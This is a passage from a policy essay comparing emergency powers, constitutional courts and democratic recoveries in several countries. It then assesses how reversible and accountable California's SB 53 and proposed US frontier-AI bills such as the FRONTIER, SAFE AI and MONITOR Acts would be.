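Case studies are easy to cherry-pick, so it would help to compare many countries. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, who have done the most work on this, built an index of the emergency powers in national constitutions. A country scores higher if its executive can declare an emergency alone and on many grounds, and if the declaration lets the executive do more, such as dissolve parliament, suspend rights or censor the press.

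In a study of natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt applied the index to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011. Using regressions that controlled for the severity of the disaster, they found that the more the constitution favoured the executive, the more people died, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strong emergency powers saved lives by helping governments act quickly. Where an emergency was easier to declare, governments also respected human rights less after a disaster. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Their later work on Covid-19 found that many governments had used the pandemic to restrict the media, and that many had relied on executive decrees instead of a formal emergency, much as South Africa did with its disaster law.

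These results are a reason not to assume that more power means a better response. But they are weak evidence that changing a constitution would change the outcome, because countries do not get their constitutions at random. A country with a history of coups may give its president wide emergency powers and also have badly built houses and few ambulances, so it would lose more people in an earthquake whatever its constitution allowed. Stability may also be the reason stable countries have mild emergency clauses. Gowder cites an observation by the political scientists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino that unstable democracies use emergency powers far more than stable ones, often to protect the government of the day.

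Constitutions also rarely change, so researchers have few chances to observe one country before and after a reform. The American states that restricted their governors at about the same time may offer a better comparison, since they share a national constitution, a currency and a federal disaster agency.

### Which designs assume a visible crisis that ends

South Korea's rule worked because everybody could see the emergency. The president declared martial law on television, helicopters landed outside the National Assembly, and members knew they had to get there. If the emergency measure were a confidential order to an AI company, parliament might not know that it should meet. Germany's state of defence has a similar limit because it assumes an armed attack, and a slow theft of model weights or months of AI-assisted hacking might never clearly count as one.

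Ackerman's rule of rising majorities depends on the assumption that the danger, or at least the fear of it, fades. If AI-assisted hacking never ends, then after six months a fifth of the legislature could end powers that were still needed. Ackerman could answer that his rule is meant to push lasting dangers into ordinary law, as the Colombian court did with chronic violence. But when France moved its emergency powers into ordinary law, they became permanent. For a danger that never ends, the safeguards in the ordinary statute matter more than those in the emergency clause.

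Requiring an actual crisis would have stopped Yoon, who could point to no war or uprising. But if the requirement were applied strictly to AI and a test showed that a model could disable hospitals, the government could not act until somebody had used it to do so. A court could allow action on strong evidence of an imminent attack, but that evidence would often be classified and come from the government itself.

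Intelligence committees and surveillance courts work all year and in secret, so they do not need a visible crisis, or an end to one, in order to function. They do rely on a few insiders who understand what they are reviewing.

Automatic expiry and review could also work without a visible crisis if legislators attached them to each order rather than to a declared emergency. Congress could require that an open-ended order like the June letter go to a judge the next day, as a Colombian decree does, and lapse after 30 days unless the judge confirms it. The judge would have to hear from both the company and the government, and rule within weeks.

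## Courts, federal systems and elections as barriers to hollowing

When democracy is hollowed out slowly, judges rarely have anything as definite as an emergency order to review. A government might change how judges are appointed, then who runs the public broadcaster, then how votes turn into seats, and each change can pass for ordinary politics. Ginsburg and Huq (2018), in *Democracy's "Near Misses"*, think this slowness makes it harder for opponents to agree on which step is one too many, but gives them months or years to organise, which a coup would not. Opponents have used that time to resist through courts, state governments and elections, with uneven results.

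### Two courts that stopped presidents

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, under a constitution that allowed him one term. He was very popular for his war against the country's guerrillas, and in 2004 he persuaded Congress to allow two terms. The Constitutional Court let that amendment stand but hinted that there were limits to what an amendment could do. Uribe's supporters then planned a referendum on a third term.

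The Court stopped the referendum in February 2010, although Uribe had appointed four of its nine judges. It found procedural faults in the plan. It also reasoned that a president with twelve years in office would choose members of the central bank, the attorney general, the chief prosecutor, the ombudsman and many of the Court's own judges. Because these officials are meant to check the president, the Court concluded that a third term would replace the constitution instead of amending it.

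Uribe obeyed. Ginsburg and Huq suggest he did so because the Court was popular and he expected to govern through a stand-in, his defence minister Juan Manuel Santos. Santos won the presidency but distanced himself from Uribe. After winning re-election in 2014, he had the single-term limit restored.

The Court's reasoning is risky to apply generally because the constitution does not say which amendments amount to a replacement. Judges can also interpret a constitution loosely to help a president. In 2016, Bolivian voters refused to let Evo Morales run again, but the next year the country's constitutional court allowed him to, holding that term limits violated his human rights.

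South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol on 4 April 2025, by eight votes to none, for declaring martial law. The National Assembly had impeached him in December with 204 votes, four more than it needed, and at least a dozen came from his own party. When the case reached the court, a single dissent could have kept him in office, because removal requires six judges and three of the nine seats were empty. The acting president refused to appoint the judges the Assembly had elected. The Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement filled two of the seats.

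Both courts were judging something obvious, a third term in one case and troops at parliament in the other. Neither had to determine whether a long software contract or a secret test threshold had taken a decision away from voters.

### Who chooses judges and who can dismiss them

Many constitutions declare that judges are independent, including some in countries where judges do as they are told. Melton and Ginsburg, in *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?*, tested which written protections go with independence in practice. They looked for six of them in the world's constitutions:

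- an explicit statement that the judiciary is independent
- appointment for life
- selection by a judicial council or by at least two separate bodies
- a removal procedure that a simple majority of politicians cannot complete alone
- a short list of grounds for removal, such as crime or serious misconduct
- a ban on cutting judges' pay

They then compared these rules with a measure of how independently each country's judges actually behaved. Only the rules on selection and removal made a difference, and they worked in combination. A president who cannot dismiss judges but chooses all of them only has to wait for vacancies, and one who can dismiss judges need not care who chose them. The effect was strongest in authoritarian regimes and in countries where other institutions already checked the executive.

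The study cannot fully separate cause from effect, because politicians who already respect judges are more likely to write good rules for choosing them. But the result fits the Colombian and Korean courts. In Colombia the president, the Supreme Court and the highest administrative court each nominate a third of the judges, and the Senate elects them. In South Korea the president, the Assembly and the chief justice each choose three.

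Politicians cannot remove the 15 judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, but a simple majority of the lower house elects them all. The Law and Justice party won that majority in October 2015. The outgoing parliament had just elected five judges, two of them to seats that would become vacant only after the new parliament first met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament elected five others, and Duda swore in most of them overnight, hours before the Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had lawfully filled three of the seats.

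A new statute then required 13 judges to hear important cases. Only 12 held undisputed seats, so the Tribunal could not reach 13 without admitting judges it considered improperly elected. In March 2016 the Tribunal struck the statute down anyway, and the government refused to publish the judgment. The Tribunal president's term ended that December, and his successor let the disputed judges sit. In October 2020 the Tribunal, which had kept its name and powers, abolished the legal ground on which nearly all abortions in Polish hospitals had been performed, a change the government had failed to get through parliament.

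Two separate bodies provide little safeguard if one party controls both. Huq told Gultasli that the US Supreme Court has always been political because presidents nominate federal judges and the Senate confirms them. He argues that the Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity from prosecution encouraged officials to act as though the law no longer applied to them.

In December 2024, German legislators wrote the size of their Constitutional Court and its judges' single 12-year terms into the constitution, so that a simple majority could no longer add seats or shorten terms. They were responding to events in Poland and Hungary, and acted before Germany had a similar problem.

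### Finland, Colombia and Sri Lanka

Ginsburg and Huq study three near misses, which they define as cases where a working democracy deteriorates and then at least partly recovers within a few years.

| | Finland, 1929–32 | Colombia, 2010 | Sri Lanka, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lapua, a violent far-right movement | A third term for a popular president | A president who gave his brothers key ministries and sought a third term |
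| Unelected officials | The army's commander opposed the rebels, and judges punished their violence harshly | One court blocked the referendum while another oversaw prosecutions of politicians tied to paramilitaries | Army and police chiefs and the attorney general resisted a plan to annul the vote |
| Party elites | A conservative president whom Lapua had backed ordered its leaders' arrest | Uribe obeyed, and his successor broke with him | The former health minister ran against his old boss |
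| Voters | Moved right in 1930; a centre-left coalition governed by 1937 | Mostly admired Uribe | Elected the challenger |

Finland came closest to violence. Twelve thousand supporters of the Lapua movement marched on Helsinki in the summer of 1930, and others kidnapped opponents and dumped them across the Soviet border. The government banned communist newspapers without clear legal authority. When armed members gathered at the town of Mäntsälä in early 1932 and demanded a new government, President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud declared a state of emergency and asked the rank and file over the radio to go home. Parties from the Social Democrats to the Agrarian Union had meanwhile formed a "lawfulness front" against the movement. Most Finnish conservatives in the end did not work with it, unlike Italian and German conservatives, who chose to work with their fascists.

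In Sri Lanka, Mahinda Rajapaksa called a snap election with a six-week campaign. Maithripala Sirisena announced his candidacy a day later, and almost fifty parties and civic groups united behind him. Ginsburg and Huq credit the head of the elections department with preventing violence and intimidation at the polls.

They conclude that unelected people were indispensable in all three cases. This is awkward for a theory of democratic control, because the generals and judges who protected voters' power were largely outside voters' control. It also complicates the US Supreme Court's argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* that officials are accountable when the president can dismiss them, since an election official whom Rajapaksa could have dismissed that morning might have been less firm.

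Sri Lanka's later history shows that such a rescue may last only a few years. In October 2018 Sirisena himself named Rajapaksa prime minister and then dissolved parliament, but the Supreme Court ruled the dissolution unlawful. Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency in 2019, and parliament restored many of the presidential powers it had cut after 2015. Gotabaya fled during mass protests in 2022.

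### Divided power as a brake and as a shelter

Second chambers and state governments can slow hollowing by making a central government seek their cooperation. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the Polish government wanted to hold a presidential election by post. The opposition had a narrow majority in the Senate, which could not block the necessary law but could delay it for 30 days, and it used nearly all of them. When the lower house overruled the Senate, three days remained before the vote and a junior coalition partner had rebelled. The election did not take place on the planned date. Poles voted in person that summer, and the incumbent, Andrzej Duda, still won.

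American elections are harder to seize because state and local officials run them. Huq said that taking them over would be extraordinarily costly for a federal government, and he thinks this is why Trump pressed Congress for a law to bring parts of the process under federal control. In November 2026 the president's party lost control of Congress. That is consistent with Huq's point, but it doesn't show how the elections would have gone under a more centralised system.

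The same division of power has also protected undemocratic rule within states. From the 1890s, southern states used poll taxes and literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and southern senators used filibusters to block civil rights bills. In Mississippi, fewer than 7 percent of eligible Black voters were registered in 1964. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act the next year, and by 1967 about 60 percent were registered. A central government with fewer obstacles might have acted decades earlier, but if the South had controlled it, it might also have imposed Mississippi's rules on the whole country. The division of power now protects a milder practice. Huq points out that politicians in Texas, Florida and then states run by Democrats have redrawn congressional districts until almost none are competitive.

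### The European Union's court and its money

The European Union has both restrained and protected member governments that hollow out democracy. *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy* (Kelemen 2026) describes how Orbán exploited the EU. Its subsidies helped pay for his system, and the main centre-right group in the European Parliament kept Fidesz as a member until 2021. The treaties allow the other governments to suspend a member's voting rights, but only if they first agree unanimously that it has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Poland and Hungary each promised to block such a finding against the other.

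The EU's Court of Justice did better where it could act quickly on one specific law. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which forced out more than twenty of them. The Court ordered Poland to reinstate them that October, months before its final ruling, and the government complied within weeks. Speed mattered because permanent replacements would have made the change much harder to undo. Later fines worked less well. Poland ran up more than €500 million in penalties over a new disciplinary system for judges but made only partial changes.

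The European Commission then withheld much larger sums. Law and Justice abolished the disputed disciplinary chamber in 2022 but kept its influence over judicial appointments, so the Commission continued to withhold most of the money. After Donald Tusk's coalition replaced Law and Justice, the Commission cleared the way in February 2024 for payments of up to €137 billion, based on a reform plan and some early steps, although most of the promised laws had not passed. It had a sensible reason to help a government it trusted, but Law and Justice could now say that the Commission had been waiting for a different election result.

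Hungary's case reflects less well on the Commission. In December 2023, the Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary after some judicial reforms, the day before a summit at which EU leaders needed Orbán's cooperation on Ukraine. Much of the rest remained frozen. Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026) put the blocked amount at €16 billion in June 2026, with a deadline of 31 August for part of it. Gizińska, in *Technocratic renewal*, puts the figure at about €18 billion and lists its release among the new government's priorities.

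The loss of money did not persuade the ruling party in either country to give up the institutions it had captured. It probably helped the opposition, which could promise voters that a change of government would bring the money back. It is hard to say how many votes this changed, since voters also cared about inflation, corruption and public services.

### Two elections with almost the same vote

The winners of Poland's 2023 election and Hungary's 2026 election had both promised to restore the rule of law and won similar shares of the vote, but the law gave them very different powers. In Poland, the three allied lists that backed Tusk won about 54 percent. In Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2 percent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary’s post-Orban reckoning*.

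| | Poland after October 2023 | Hungary after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Winners' share of seats | 54% of the lower house | 71% of the only house |
| Change of government | Two months after the vote | 30 days after the vote |
| President from the old camp | Stayed and vetoed bills | Signed the amendment that ended his term |
| Constitutional court | Judges stayed, and the government stopped publishing their rulings | A new age limit ended several judges' terms |
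| Public broadcaster | A minister replaced its managers under company law | The government suspended its news service |

Tusk's coalition had 248 of 460 seats and would have needed up to 276 to override a presidential veto. President Duda vetoed bills or sent them to the Tribunal that Law and Justice had filled. In June 2025 voters narrowly elected Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, to a five-year term as president. The coalition could change ministers, budgets and much of the daily work of government, but not the president, the Tribunal or the status of perhaps 3,000 judges appointed under the disputed rules. It also failed to restore the abortion law, partly because of its own divisions. A decriminalisation bill lost by three votes in July 2024 after conservatives in the coalition refused to support it.

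Magyar benefited from a seat bonus that Orbán had designed for himself. The result almost mirrored that of 2022, when Fidesz turned 54 percent of the vote into 67.8 percent of the seats (Sadurski 2026, *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*). This time Fidesz won 38 percent of the vote and 26 percent of the seats. Turnout rose from 69.6 to 79 percent. Orbán conceded within hours (Mounk, *The Post-Populist Dilemma*). The new government took office on 12 May, the fastest handover since 1990 according to Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026).

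With two-thirds of the seats, Tisza could amend the constitution and every law that needed a special majority. It started in June with a retroactive eight-year limit on prime ministers, which in practice bars Orbán from returning to the job, as OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026) explains. On 13 July parliament passed a second amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz absent. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) reports that it targeted President Tamás Sulyok, limited members of parliament to 12 years and created an authority to look for financial abuses under Orbán. The government had already closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents saw as a tool for intimidating critics. Sulyok could have refused to sign and faced impeachment, but he signed and stepped down. According to The Irish Times' *Hungary's president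 steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026), he said he respected the letter of the law and had no choice.

A parliamentary majority of any size needs years, not just a vote, to rebuild a competent civil service or an independent press. Scheppele describes Hungary as a hollowed-out state with empty coffers, where officials and citizens have lost democratic habits over four terms. In an interview with ECPS, she listed the electoral system among the urgent repairs, along with the Constitutional Court and judicial checks. Repairing the electoral system would require Tisza to give up the bonus that brought it 71 percent of the seats. Scheppele called the next election the real test of Hungarian democracy.

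These two cases also test the claim that voters can reverse a decision only while all five conditions of reversal hold. On paper, Hungary had lost the condition of legal change, because an ordinary majority would have been too small to amend Orbán's laws. Voters restored that condition by electing a majority large enough to amend them, which then used that power. Polish voters did not elect a large enough majority, and most of the entrenched arrangements stayed. The list of conditions therefore still holds, but a lost condition can sometimes return. Relying on this is risky, because the Hungarian reversal took 16 years and depended on an electoral rule that happened to favour the challenger.

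### Restoring legality by irregular means

A government that follows rules its predecessor wrote to entrench itself may never be able to repair them, but breaking those rules sets a precedent for later governments. Tusk's ministers faced this problem within a week of taking office. The culture minister used the state's rights as owner to dismiss the heads of public television and radio, bypassing the media council that Law and Justice had created. When Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, the minister put the companies into liquidation. The justice minister removed the national prosecutor by declaring that his appointment had never been valid. From March 2024 the government stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments, a tactic Law and Justice had used in 2016.

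*Magyar's Budapest, and the limits of de-Orbánisation*, a post on the personal blog jamieclaw (2026), complains that the methods Tusk's government used in Poland were procedurally indistinguishable from the wrongs they were meant to correct. The comparison is fair to the procedures but leaves out the history. Law and Justice ignored a lawfully composed court, while Tusk's government ignored one that included judges in seats belonging to other people. Still, Tusk's government decided for itself whether it had to obey the court, and the next government can claim the same right.

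Magyar had the votes to act by formally lawful means, but critics still objected to how he used them. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) accepted that the government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's stacking of institutions, but objected that the July amendment removed named office-holders without a hearing and that the public had five days to comment on it. Parliament could have impeached the president, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the case, and it was headed by Péter Polt, another Orbán-era official whom Magyar wanted to remove. The amendment addressed this by setting a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which Polt had already reached.

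Fidesz had forced out senior judges in a similar way in 2011, and the EU's Court of Justice found that change unlawful. The parallel is imperfect because Fidesz later lifted an age limit to keep five constitutional judges it preferred, which lets Tisza's supporters describe their amendment as a repair. According to Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026), Fidesz has complained to the Venice Commission that five constitutional judges lost their posts early and that people have few remedies against the new financial authority. Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026) reports that the commission is due to take up the matter on 11 and 12 December and will also answer questions from the government.

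Before the election, when a two-thirds victory looked almost impossible, Hungarian lawyers were asking how a government with a bare majority could restore democracy if Fidesz could block every important law. In *The Rule of Law Writ Large*, Scheppele (2025) argued that because Hungary had freely joined the EU and the European human rights system, a new government could break a domestic rule when necessary to meet their standards. It would start with rulings against Hungary, then apply the principles in rulings against other countries, and finally follow non-binding recommendations. Orbán's government could not have used this permission, because its changes moved away from the European standards. Scheppele calls this "asymmetric rupture".

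The idea is attractive because neither side writes the standard, but that standard also restricts the people doing the repair. In *Baka v. Hungary* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Hungary because Fidesz had used constitutional changes to end the Supreme Court president's term early and left him no court where he could contest it. That precedent supports rebuilding the courts, but it counts against removing Polt the way Tisza did. It gives less protection to Sulyok, who held a political office. So a bare majority that followed Scheppele's rule strictly might have had to treat some of Orbán's judges more gently than Magyar's two-thirds majority did.

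Social Europe describes a trilemma in which Magyar must undo the damage quickly, prevent Orbán's side from returning and respect constitutional norms. The end-of-August deadline, with billions of euros at stake, gave Magyar good reason to move quickly, but it does not explain why removing a largely ceremonial president needed a five-day consultation.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, argues that an election does not authorise a majority to hollow out institutions that protect national self-government. This principle is right, and it applied equally to Orbán in 2010. The Center for American Progress supports dismantling Orbán's system but warns that Tisza could rebuild it around itself unless it limits its own power. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) describes the new government's first hundred days as the biggest political shift since 2010.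 Judging from that period, the government has been much quicker to remove its opponents' advantages than its own.

### Whether legal design matters at all

Sceptics see a simpler story in these cases. Orbán lost under the rules he had written, so the rules cannot have been what mattered. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A constitutional rule does nothing unless people with power enforce it or obey it.
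2. They do so when organised citizens and rival parties make disobedience costly.
3. Where that pressure exists, democracies survive under poor rules, and where it is missing, good rules fail.
4. Legal design therefore makes little difference of its own.

Good evidence supports the early premises. Hungary's electoral system was much the same in 2026, when Tisza won, as in 2022, when a united opposition lost badly. The main changes between the two elections were political. *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy* (Végh 2026) attributes the win to an opposition that adapted its strategy, coordinated across sectors and was ready when the regime lost legitimacy. South Korean presidents faced similar rules on martial law in 1952 and 2024, but only the president in 2024 obeyed them.

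The conclusion goes too far. If design made no difference, the winners in Poland and Hungary would have had similar freedom to act, because their vote shares were nearly equal. Instead, seat bonuses, vetoes and terms of office decided what each new government could change. Colombia is also hard for the sceptic to explain. President Uribe was popular, Congress had approved the referendum, and no party was strong enough to stop him. A court was able to stop him partly because he had not chosen most of its judges. Uribe obeyed for political reasons, as a sceptic could point out, but he would not have faced that decision without the ruling.

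Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found in *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) that governments were more likely to respect rights that organisations use, such as the rights to form unions and parties, than rights that individuals must defend alone. This suggests that a rule helps most when an organised group has a reason to enforce it. How well a law governing decisions about AI worked would therefore depend partly on whether it gave anyone the job of enforcing it. A right to sue might give that role to a consumer group or a state attorney general.

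### The cases where nothing happened

Most of this evidence comes from dramatic cases, which can make courts and officials look weaker or stronger than they are. Researchers who study only failed democracies will mostly find courts that failed to help, while those who study only recoveries, as Ginsburg and Huq do, will mostly find brave officials and cannot tell how often equally brave officials lost.

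Ginsburg and Huq tried to find near misses less selectively by searching three democracy indices for countries whose scores fell and then recovered. The indices had no case in common. Freedom House's ratings showed the pattern in Bolivia, Guyana and Sri Lanka, in different decades. Polity's scores showed it in four countries, all with coups, and those of V-Dem, a project based in Sweden, showed it in little besides India in the 1970s. Ginsburg and Huq then chose their three cases by reading country specialists.

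*Democracy in Trouble* partly avoids this problem by pairing each democracy that survived a decline with one that broke down. The declines in each pair began at about the same time and from about the same score. For example, it pairs Bulgaria from 2001, which started at 0.72 on V-Dem's electoral index, with India from 2000, which started at 0.74. This keeps researchers from choosing countries to compare simply because both were in the news. But two countries with the same score can still differ in wealth, size or history, and neither method covers leaders who never tried to weaken democracy.

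An invented example shows how much those missing cases could matter. Suppose ten countries have strong courts and ten have weak ones. Where courts are weak, all ten leaders try to escape their term limits and six succeed. Where courts are strong, eight leaders expect to lose and never try, while the two most powerful try and succeed. Someone who studied only the attempts would find a success rate of 100 percent against strong courts and 60 percent against weak ones, and might conclude that strong courts are useless. But across all twenty countries, leaders escape their limits in 20 percent of those with strong courts and 60 percent of those with weak ones. Nobody knows the real figures, because a leader who drops such a plan rarely announces it.

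### Refusals, leaks and time

In nearly every case, the barrier depended on people refusing to cooperate. Rajapaksa could not annul an election without soldiers and police officers, and the Lapua rebels could not win without the army. A government whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and police would need fewer people's consent. Judges would still issue rulings, but those also depend on officials to carry them out.

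Voters often learned what was happening because somebody talked. In Colombia, investigators found a paramilitary leader's computer that revealed his ties to politicians. Magyar's political career began with a scandal in February 2024, when journalists reported that Hungary's then president had pardoned a man who helped cover up child abuse. Magyar, an insider recently divorced from the former justice minister, broke with Fidesz and published a recording in which she described officials tampering with evidence in a corruption case. If a few engineers and an AI system had done the officials' work, fewer people would have known about it, and software that searched every employee's messages might have identified the source before the information got out. But AI could also help reporters, who can now search a large leak in hours.

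Time is the hardest of the three to replace. Magyar took 26 months to go from his first interview to victory, and Poland's opposition took eight years. AI may help campaigners organise faster, but election dates and court calendars will not move up as a result. In 26 months, an AI developer can release several generations of models, and a ministry can let go of the staff who knew how to work without AI.

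## Testing current AI laws and bills for reversibility

The laws that earlier legislators passed partly determine how much a new majority can do before the next election. The United States still has no general federal statute on frontier AI. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which resemble it, take effect in January 2027. Three serious bills are before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.

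SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act can be compared closely because they share a basic approach and much of their wording. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act entered the House on 23 July 2026 and went to two committees. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, so Congress would no longer be voting on the July text, but that text still shows how the two sponsors answered these questions together.

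SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and both define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model. The *FRONTIER Act* also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and the very largest must also retain a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safety measures are good enough. The commerce secretary could order a developer to halt a model, a power that SB 53 gives to nobody.

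| Question | California's SB 53 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|
| What can the public read? | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions (§ 22757.12) | The same, plus redacted audits and assessments (ss. 4(a), (c), (d), (f); 5(j)) |
| What stays closed? | Incident reports, which are exempt from the public records law (§ 22757.13) | Verifiers' reports held by the government, which are exempt from information requests (s. 5(r)) |
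| Who can go to court? | The state attorney general, for fines (§ 22757.15); whistleblowers, over retaliation (Labor Code § 1107.1) | The federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in (ss. 4(j), 5(p)) |
| How fast is a challenge? | No special timetable | 30 days for a dispute over redactions in an assessment (s. 5(j)(2)) |
| Who chooses the decision-makers? | The governor appoints the emergency services director; voters elect the attorney general | The commerce secretary appoints the under secretary (s. 2(21)) and has the final say on halting a model (s. 8(b)(4)) |
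| Does any power expire? | No | Halt orders lapse, but the secretary can renew them (ss. 8(b)(4), 8(d)(1)) |
| What does the legislature receive? | Yearly anonymised totals of incidents (§ 22757.13) and advice on updating definitions (§ 22757.14) | Yearly anonymised totals of incidents from 2028 (s. 4(l)) and a report on the verifiers' independence (s. 7) |
| Could a later majority repeal it without losing staff or systems? | Yes, since the state runs no tests and issues no licences | Yes, but most of the testing skill would be in private firms (s. 5) |

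California's law scores well on legal and practical change mainly because it does so little. A new legislature could repeal it quickly without disrupting anything. A good score on reversibility therefore does not mean that a law protects anyone.

### Who can object

Both texts let attorneys general, but not ordinary people, sue a developer that breaks the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, anyone may report a safety incident, but the under secretary must review only the developers' own reports and "may" review the public's. If a developer blacks out too much of a verifier's assessment, the under secretary can review the redactions on her own initiative or at the request of the federal or a state attorney general. A reporter who suspects that something important was blacked out has to persuade one of these officials to act.

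The bill's best feature is that it lets state attorneys general from both parties enforce it. If the federal government ignores a friendly company's violations, a state can sue. But under section 4(j), once the federal attorney general sues over a violation, state suits over the same violation must wait, and they resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a donor could sue, settle for a small fine in a binding judgment, and so prevent the states from pursuing the violation. Letting states object to a settlement before a judge approves it would close most of this gap.

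Victims would have little recourse against a careless verifier. Section 5(q) protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection makes it more important that people can read the assessments.

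Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also objected that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and displaced state safeguards. California protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and outsiders would probably never discover on their own several of the incidents its law covers, such as a theft of model weights.

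### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Section 2(1) of the FRONTIER Act treats a model as acceptably safe when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Measurement alone can't settle whether a model meets that test. Suppose a model will probably speed up cancer research and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill a hundred people. A verifier could calculate an expected loss of 0.1 lives, but it would still have to decide how to count a delayed cure and whether a hundred deaths in one disaster are worse than a hundred scattered deaths.

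These are the value choices that Paul Tucker would leave to elected politicians. Under the bill, a private verifier makes them first, using benchmarks it proposed in its licence application. The under secretary approves the application and can revoke the licence, so there is some public control. But verifiers sell a service to the developers they assess, and a developer may prefer a verifier that puts a high value on benefits. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

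The under secretary is closer to the president than her title suggests. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce, while the secretary would appoint this one without confirmation. It suggests that this is left over from an earlier draft, which gave the same duties to the head of the federal testing centre. Congress could easily fix this by requiring confirmation. That would not protect her from dismissal, but senators could at least question her in public about how she would weigh benefits against risks.

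### Thresholds that can only go up

Section 3(f) lets the under secretary raise, but not lower, the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the law. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, those models fall outside the law until Congress amends it.

Officials can therefore exempt a model by regulation, after public comment and a 180-day wait, but covering a smaller model requires an act of Congress. The difference is defensible, because computing power gets cheaper and a fixed figure would gradually catch small companies that pose no great danger. Congress also may not want officials to extend their own authority. But the bill tells the under secretary to set the figures so that they cover the developers who present catastrophic risk, and she cannot do that if it requires a figure lower than the one in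 the statute.

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. An American version could let the under secretary lower the threshold for a year at a time. Each change would lapse unless Congress adopted it. Like the 30-day limit in the ARTICLE ONE Act, this would not count as a legislative veto.

### SAFE AI and MONITOR

The other two bills would give the government more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, and would require models to meet government standards. In September, a coalition of campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had asked the Senate for binding standards of this kind, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

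Government evaluators would make it easier for a later majority to tighten, loosen or end testing, because the government would already employ people who knew how the existing tests worked. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers, so a majority that lost confidence in those firms would have to build a public testing staff almost from nothing. Government evaluators who work in a company's offices may come to share its views, though, so they would need to rotate between companies.

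Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. They worry that this delay is too long for safety. It is also risky for democratic control, because the secretary could halt models for a year and a half without most of the system that should inform those decisions. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises due process and reserves the power for "a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such a phrase calls for judgment and does not specify what evidence would be enough. Its criticism extends to California, where official recommendations in November proposed giving the state power to order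 emergency shutdowns.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, and so in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Whether to forbid it may be the most consequential decision in AI policy. An agency can act faster than Congress, but a president who disliked the limit could have it lifted just as fast. Congress could require the centre to publish any change to the limit, with reasons, some weeks before it took effect, so that voters and legislators had time to object.

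Senator Adam Schiff argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He then introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's present approach, which Conner (2026) called a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The rules of that system were still unpublished when Conner wrote, whereas a statute would at least let people read them.

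Licensing has a great advantage when a mistake cannot be undone, because the government decides before anyone can download the model. But it also lets officials punish a company by delaying its application, without having to sign an order and give a reason that a judge can examine, as they would to halt a model already on sale.

A deadline would solve this, but the rule would then depend on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that a similar proposal from OpenAI would let developers release a model if government testers did not finish in time. A hostile administration could weaken such a rule by leaving testing posts empty. A better rule would send an overdue application to a judge, who could order a decision within days or give the testers more time if they showed why they needed it.

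### What the FRONTIER Act gets right and wrong about halting a model

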